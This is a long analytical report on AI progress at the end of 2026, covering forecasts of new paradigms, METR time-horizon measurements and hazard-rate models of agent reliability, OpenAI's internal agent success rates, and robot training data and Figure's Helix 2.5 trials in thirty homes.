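Before leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just ..." His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, systems that predict the consequences of actions. LeCun's design compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using an early version moved unfamiliar objects on command. Ilya Sutskever describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says it is now "the age of research again, just with big computers." Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that his company, SSI, had raised $7 billion and might soon show its first product.

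The blogger Scott Alexander thinks sceptics could be right about language models and still be wrong to expect a long delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he estimates how soon an advance as big as the transformer might come. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years should last about *a* more. One version gives the chance of waiting longer than *t* years as

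*P*(wait > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for a comparable advance is nine years, and the chance of one within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He expects companies to adopt a new method quickly because they already own the computers to run it on.

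Lindy's Law uses only the time since the last advance, which is little information. The next big advance might also leave a particular ceiling in place. If only half of such advances would remove it, the chance of removing it within three years falls to about one in eight. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning. He replies that the field now has far more researchers and that AI will increasingly help them.

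The sceptics' estimates aren't much longer. Patel thinks human-level continual learning will take another five to ten years, and Ruthenis roughly guesses that the remaining insights will take five to fifteen. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. Alexander thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works, but OpenAI has already hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to study new designs.

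Total progress can stay smooth even though each method has a ceiling, if the methods overlap. Suppose each method's contribution follows an S-curve that takes two years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final height, and each curve starts two years after the previous one. The combined rate of progress then stays within about 20% of its average. If one method comes two years late, there is a long lull. The rate falls to about a tenth of the average in the middle of the gap and stays below half the average for more than two years. If the method never comes, progress plateaus.

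Recent history fits the overlapping pattern. Reinforcement learning took over when pretraining stalled, and pretraining recovered in 2026. Jay's forecasts of what AI software could do were fairly accurate, apparently because reasoning models supplied the gains that Jay had expected from continual learning. But these cases don't guarantee that another method will be ready the next time one stalls. Even Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" if scaling fails, while companies try out ideas they already have, and that could count as a lull under the definition used here.

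### How the predictions have turned out

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that by 2025 the exciting work would be in running models for longer before they answered, not in making them bigger. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* looks back on his forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the forecasts Cotra made that January. The table lists these alongside the predictions already described.

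| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: by 2025, running models longer matters more than making them bigger | Reasoning models drove much of the progress after September 2024 | Right |
| Jay, 2023: models train daily on their own use from 2024 | Jay found no sign of this in January 2026 | Wrong on timing |
| Ruthenis, March 2025: GPT-5 is a smaller step than GPT-4.5 was | Both steps were about 12 points on Epoch's index | Narrowly wrong |
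| Ruthenis: reports of AI discoveries prove misleading | AI found proofs of famous open problems | Wrong in mathematics |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning brings little where answers are hard to check | The clearest gains are still in programming and mathematics | Open, with some support |
| Patel, December 2025: AI companies start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 | Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year | Probably too cautious |
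| Cotra, January 2026: AI can't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year | Cotra decided by summer that AI had overtaken this, then found the case less clear | Probably too cautious |

The mathematical results counted most against the sceptics' predictions. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, although a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. AI also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. In the same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes those proofs and reports a new algorithm for the cheapest way to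 connect a network. The algorithm's three human authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come close enough to Ruthenis's exception that the forecasts for the 2030s should get much less weight than they did in March 2025. It is hard to see how a set of memorized points could contain the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. The narrower claim about checking still holds, because a computer can check a formal proof. Byrnes said in the spring of 2026 that language models had produced no useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. A correct new proof doesn't by itself refute that, since it may not introduce a new way of thinking.

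Optimists have also made wrong predictions, Jay about continual learning and ryan_greenblatt about how far reinforcement learning might lengthen time horizons by August 2025. Larger predictions are still unresolved. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

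### What a ceiling would look like

A year of flat scores doesn't by itself show whether current learning methods have reached a ceiling or progress has only paused. If training compute also stayed flat that year, the likely cause is a shortage, and more chips should restart progress. A ceiling is more likely if compute grew fourfold and scores still didn't improve. Outsiders often can't tell which happened, because companies publish little about how much compute they use to train each model.

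Time-horizon tests might not reveal a ceiling on long-horizon agents, because they give the model a self-contained task in tidy conditions, and Ruthenis objects that real work is messier. A better test would put an agent with fixed weights into one company and compare its work in the tenth week with its work in the first. If its notes made it no better at the job, and newer models also failed to improve, that would support the sceptics. A single day's work requires much less learning on the job, so agents could reach the one-day threshold even if Byrnes is right.

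If current learning methods had a ceiling in robotics, robots would keep improving in the homes where companies had collected data, but their success in unfamiliar homes would barely rise, and the hundredth chore would need as many demonstrations as the tenth. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If they can do this in homes outside their training data, Patel's best example will be much less convincing.

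Video generators don't need continual learning, meaning learning after release, to make a film, but a poor understanding of the physical world may limit them. World Labs, a company that builds world models, says that current interactive video systems produce "what a viewer would see, not what is", and that a city may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. If larger models made sharper pictures but objects kept vanishing or changing shape just as often per minute, extra compute would improve short clips without bringing a coherent film closer.

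General robot control is the most at risk of the three capabilities of hitting a ceiling, because training data is scarce and no training set can cover every place and object a robot might encounter.

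## Long-horizon agents: how errors add up and how far agents get

Agents that work on a computer are less short of training data than robots, but each additional hour of work gives them another chance to make a mistake that ruins the result. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons to the public, observed that agents struggle to string many actions together more often than they lack the skill or knowledge for a single one.

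Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it finishes the 500-step task 61% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data. His model describes each agent by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes a mistake that ruins the task, given that it has not yet made one. Time here is how long a person would need for the work, which may be much longer than the agent takes.

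If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially with the length of the task, just as a radioactive substance decays:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

*S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

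*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ · ln *p* / ln 0.5.

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 0.0145 times as long. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time and 35-minute tasks 99% of the time.

Ord's model fitted METR's early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was below the 0.32 that the model predicts, but within the margin of error. Ord's curve also matched the data about as well as METR's, although it has only one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

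If the model is right, agents become reliable at tasks of a given length a predictable time after they first succeed at half of them. When horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about six months after the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 22 months after it, and the 99.9% horizon about 34 months after it. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by about three and a half years.

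### What error recovery changes

In the half-life model, every mistake is fatal, but people and agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, its half-life becomes ten times as long, and it finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. An agent can therefore become much better at long tasks by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

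For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers read transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. But agents still struggled when they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback to reveal their mistakes.

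People seem to recover from errors better than AI agents do. In METR's data, people's success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, it would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it stayed above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed steps, but he also pointed out that the data mixed people of different ability, which would produce a similar curve even if nobody corrected anything.

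In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here λ sets the length of task an agent can manage, and *k* sets how the hazard rate changes over time. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Better models had a larger λ but about the same *k*.

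The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR's curve is *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^β), with β set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. In METR's first paper, that ratio was usually between a sixth and a quarter.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
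| 90% horizon | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Success on 160-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 23% |

With a falling hazard rate, the agent does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. The curves agree fairly well in the middle, where most of the data are, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. Ord reports that in the actual fits, the 99% horizons from the Weibull curve and METR's differ about twentyfold, and the data don't favor either curve. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and nobody knows how long a task agents can complete that reliably.

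### Falling hazard, or a mixture of tasks?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can produce exactly the same falling curve as agents getting safer as they go, so the curve alone doesn't prove that agents get safer.

Suppose an agent's half-life is 100 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, half of its tasks are of each kind, and its hazard rate stays constant during each task. Its average success rate falls from 100% to 75% as task length increases from zero to one hour. Between ten and eleven hours it falls only from 46.7% to 46.4%, because the agent already fails nearly all hard tasks of that length. Anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes much less likely to fail as a task goes on.

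Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four attempts out of four should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon, however much tasks differ. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this gives a *k* of about 1.6, meaning that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

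But this calculation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one given number and adds another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but 573 of 800 long ones.

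Three further experiments gave the same result. In one, which used chains of 48 and 96 steps, the success of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's decline seems to have come mostly from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, and much less from being asked for more answers.

The models are small and the task is artificial, so the effects are probably a different size in the best coding agents. Still, the results show that a long task can be harder than the difficulty of its individual steps would suggest. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so its data can't establish how the hazard rate changes over the course of a task.

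Agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time, which may matter more to someone who wants to use one. Zhao notes that in 83% of cases, METR's repeated runs of one agent on one task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours can do about half of 40-hour tasks nearly every time and the others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance at each one.

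### Splitting up long projects

If agents can reliably do tasks of a certain length, a team of them might manage projects of any length. Cotra argued in March 2026 that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well into parts such as a checkout page and a stock-control panel. She suggested that many larger projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving, with some of them acting as managers.

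Dividing a project into parts reduces the risk of failure only if each part is checked and the failures are redone. Without retries, ten parts that each have an 80% chance of success have an 11% chance of all succeeding. If checks are perfect and every retry has an independent 80% chance, one retry per part raises that chance to 66%, and two raise it to 92%. Retries are much less useful when failures are consistent, since an agent that can't do a part today will probably fail at it again in an hour. However, Zhao's results suggest that an agent may do better on a part when it can't see the whole project.

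Cotra doubts that the extreme version would work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs an overall picture might itself take two months. But agents are patient and cheap enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would. When METR put the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours, agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, jobs that would take people weeks or months.

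### How METR measures time horizons

METR has a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and records how long people with the right expertise take to do them. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the odds of success:

ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = α + γ · log₂ *t*.

The slope γ is negative because longer tasks are harder. Success and failure are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(−α/γ).

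METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again.

| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | New confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
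| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Older models scored lower on the new tasks and newer ones scored higher, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Since 2019, it stayed at 196 days. The models had not changed, so part of any measured speed-up depends on which tasks METR uses. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of task difficulty and considers the new set of tasks better overall.

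The new collection was already nearly too easy to measure the best models. It had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, who works at METR, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time in February, but only four reliably.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in their update of 20 November 2026, which left more room to measure the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This agrees with the earlier results, in which the length grew from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, or one doubling every four months.

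In March, Cotra guessed that the best horizon on such software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. One more doubling after September would take it to about 80 hours. Her March guess may turn out slightly too high, after her January guess was too low, but the measurement isn't precise enough to tell.

### How far to trust the numbers

Only five of the 31 long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* had measured human completion times. The rest had estimates. METR also averaged only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people failed could count as shorter than it really was.

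ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in November 2026 with these problems in mind. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time hardly changed, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. At a doubling every 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast date for any given horizon by only about four months.

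An error that grew with task length would be worse, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have used stronger people for its harder tasks. They would have finished faster than typical experts, making the long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons would then have been growing faster than METR reports.

The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon. Zhao cites a model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. In that model, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether the estimate describes a typical task or an average over all of them. Fithian suggests publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons, especially as new task collections include longer tasks, so that readers can see where human time stops predicting difficulty.

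Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes social media posts that present the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart can't support that conclusion without evidence from other kinds of work, because it mostly covers software tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score.

### Success rates on real work

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish, without human help, the research tasks its staff give them. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

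OpenAI's reported success rates, like METR's, fall more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate implies they would complete 21% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 35%. This may just be because researchers were more selective about which long tasks they gave the agents.

OpenAI did not give agents a fixed set of tasks, and it cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers trusted agents with harder work in October, and overstate it if they had learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

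If we take the middle of each band as its length, fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. This horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast, but 2.4 hours is only about a seventeenth of the working week that METR's test suggests. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. The 80% figures are extrapolated far outside the data and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they show how agents could become much more useful on long tasks while barely improving in reliability.

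Success depended more on the kind of task than on a few extra hours of length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, since an agent may complete certain three-day tasks and still fail at most four-hour ones. But the description "can do tasks of a few days" would mislead a manager deciding what to delegate.

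Benchmark rankings can mislead in the same way. When Hong gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, six fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

### The gap between tests and work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that such internal data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He used scores on Epoch's index to estimate the 80% horizons that METR's trend implies for particular models, and compared them with figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the scenario *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

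Naam's method gives the best model available on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam responds to the objections that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for the estimate, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he used, and that some real tasks are impossible.

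The objection about the index is partly right. A fifth of METR's reported working week is eight hours, not 26.7, and using eight hours reduces the September gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to about 40-fold. Naam's extrapolation therefore explains perhaps a factor of three, but not the remaining 40-fold gap.

Anthropic's lead alone can't explain the 40-fold gap. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a gap that size corresponds to a lead of 19 months, but Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on the index by only 5 points, or about four months' progress. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Such data would show how far ahead Anthropic is on real work.

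Impossible tasks could shorten an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Some research tasks are impossible because the idea doesn't work or the request makes no sense. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the half-life model, this would make its 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter and its 50% horizon 1.3 times shorter. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, an agent could reach 80% only by completing all the others. A fair comparison with human researchers would need their success rate on the same tasks, which might also be well below 100%.

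The gap also has more ordinary causes. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours may take an outsider much longer, because the researcher already knows the code and what colleagues want. METR gives its agents a written goal and a definite test of success, whereas an employee's request often leaves out important details. These differences make METR's horizons a poor guide to how much work an agent can take over today, but the trend still has some use, because success on real tasks also rose steeply in 2026.

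### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also tested models on work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the grades for test design had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short.

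Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics mistake AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks for AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on them but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over.

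Todd cites a benchmark in which experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. He adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled during the year. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

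Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. Once experts have scored a thousand arguments, a program can check whether a model agrees with their scores, and agreeing may be much easier than producing a good argument. He also reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that these earn about 10% of revenue. This shows that people buy them, but not that an agent can plan and write a good book alone. The legal benchmark, on which even the best model failed five times out of six, is better evidence because each task requires a finished piece of work.

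Naam and Todd disagree less than they appear to. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-year lag equals a hundredfold gap. Naam's ratios of 33 and 133 correspond to lags of about 18 and 25 months, close to the "couple of years" that Todd expects agents to make up.

Naam and Todd disagree about whether the lag is growing. If horizons on OpenAI's internal work double every five months and METR's every 3.6, the gap between them roughly doubles each year, as Naam says. But a horizon that doubles every five months still grows more than fivefold in a year, so Todd is right that messy work is improving fast. For horizons measured at 80% success, the evidence so far favors Naam, though a major weakness is that neither company measured agents on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI could settle much of this by giving each new model the same few hundred old assignments.

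### Scoring the 2023 threshold

Jay correctly expected digital agents to be in common use in 2026 and to work well past the half-hour limit he had set for 2024. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, and agents completed nearly half of the tasks of two to four hours. To reach the full capability, agents must be able to do a working day's work at an 80% success rate as well as at 50%.

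| Standard | METR's checkable tasks | Work delegated at OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, 50% success | Passed | Passed at OpenAI |
| Half an hour, 80% success | Passed | Not reached, on Naam's figures of 9 to 12 minutes |
| Eight hours, 50% success | Passed in 2026 | Not reached: 35% at OpenAI on tasks of four to eight hours |
| Eight hours, 80% success | Borderline, at roughly 7 to 10 hours | Far off |

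At the end of 2026, long-horizon agents were arriving on tidy tasks with automatic scoring but not on ordinary work. Jay was right to say in his January 2026 review that they had yet to take off. But success on OpenAI's longest tasks more than doubled between March and October, the period for which it published comparable figures.

If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach eight hours around July 2027. The 80% horizon would then reach eight hours in autumn 2028 if the success curve keeps its October shape and only shifts towards longer tasks. The 2028 date is much less certain, because the curve changed shape between March and October and the estimated 80% horizon grew by only about four minutes.

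## Robot control: data, reliability and hardware

A robot can't undo breaking a glass the way a software agent can usually undo a bad edit. Robots also have much less training data, because hardly anyone has recorded the movements and forces involved in tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Better language models therefore help a robot plan a task more than they help it control its hands.

### From camera images to movements

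A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence. The company started with Google's Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights that had already learned from pictures and text to recognise things such as a fridge door, and trained it on recordings of robots at work. These recordings contain the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands sent to its motors at each moment.

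Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*).

Here *o* is the recent images and joint positions, *C* is the prompt, which includes the instruction, and *a* is the robot's next short stretch of movement. π is the probability the model gives that movement. The expression is the −log *p* penalty from pretraining with its sign reversed and a movement in place of the next token.

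A token comes from a fixed list, but a movement is a set of numbers that can take any value. In π0.7, a second network with 860 million weights produces these numbers using flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement. A simpler network that predicted the average movement would fail whenever there were several good ones. For example, if the robot passes a cup on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, the average path runs into the cup.

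Averaging good and bad recordings would also make the robot clumsy. Physical Intelligence therefore labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can then learn from failures without imitating them, because its developers prompt it at run time for fast, top-quality work with no mistakes. The prompt can also include a picture from a separate image model showing how the scene should look a moment later. The picture can show where to grip a handle, which an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out.

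A large network is too slow to make every small correction to a moving arm. *Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes one solution. A slow part of the model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part turns the result into motor commands 200 times a second.

### The 100,000-year gap

The internet has plenty of video of people using their hands, but almost no record of the forces involved. A video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the fingers press, or what commands would make a robot's motors do the same thing.

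In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings reported by then covered about one year. If companies kept collecting one year of data per year, they would need 100,000 years to catch up.

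A rough check gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need about 90,000 years to finish them.

The comparison is loose, because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of folding towels, and a household robot doesn't need to learn everything on the internet. Nobody knows how many hours of data it needs. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, and uses the figure to argue for collecting data differently.

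The gap has already narrowed. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from the Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园), reports that the company Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of data, or about 57 years, by April 2026. That amount would reduce the gap from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold.

### Four sources of robot data

In remote control, or teleoperation, a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel. This provides the data that training needs, with the video and the position of every motor recorded together. But each hour of data takes an hour of a skilled operator's time and an hour of a robot's. A small amount of data can still help a lot on a single task. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that Physical Intelligence used under nine hours of task-specific data for most of a set of difficult challenges, such as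 unlocking a door with a key. The robots succeeded about 52% of the time.

Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video of all kinds, by Goldberg's estimate. He doubts that it will help much soon, because software can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video. Companies have since found partial ways around this. Physical Intelligence found that a model with little robot training represents human and robot recordings very differently, but represents them similarly after training on many robots and tasks. It can then learn new behavior from recordings of people. In one test, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, and only the human recordings showed how to sort the eggs by color. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a humanoid learned to navigate from human video alone. But walking to a table requires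 much less precision than picking up what is on it, and video doesn't record forces.

Simulation can produce as much data as a developer's computing power allows, including a record of every simulated force. It works well for walking. The network that keeps Figure's robots balanced learned in simulation and, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny bends and rough spots that are hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, according to Goldberg. Video models could also serve as simulators, but they too would have to model contact accurately.

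Robots can also learn from their own work, which provides data on real forces, objects and mistakes. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, since better robots get more work and so collect more data. Ambi Robotics, which he cofounded, gathered 22 years' worth of recordings in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. Getting started is difficult because nobody pays for a robot until it is useful. The recordings also cover only jobs that robots can already do, so Ambi's parcel-sorting data contains no examples of other tasks, such as making beds. Goldberg recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering until robots are good enough to deploy, then expanding from one job to similar ones.

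Figure has put most of its effort into recordings of people, whom it pays to film themselves doing chores for a dataset called Index. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* that 115,000 weekly users upload about 55 minutes of video every second. That is 3,300 years of video per year, or just under five hours a week from each user. Other reports from the same month give 35 minutes a second, or 2,100 years per year. At the higher rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about three decades, or in about five years if the rate doubled every year. Quantity may therefore soon stop being the main problem, leaving the harder question of how much an hour of video of a person doing chores helps a robot learn.

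### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The robotics company Figure published the best evidence on this question on 17 September 2026. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), called working in unseen places the "holy grail for robotics".

Figure describes the results as zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training on the places or objects in the test, though it was trained on the three chores. Figure took one model pretrained on Index, trained a separate version for each chore on data from other places, and left each version unchanged across all 30 homes. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the chores.

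Partial success earned no credit. Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or place two pillows and spread a duvet. It had up to a minute per toy and three minutes per towel. The attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. For comparison, Figure ran the same trials using a model with the same design and task data but no pretraining. 박정환 (2026) reproduced the counts from Figure's chart in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, posted on a Korean developers' forum.

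| Chore | Without pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
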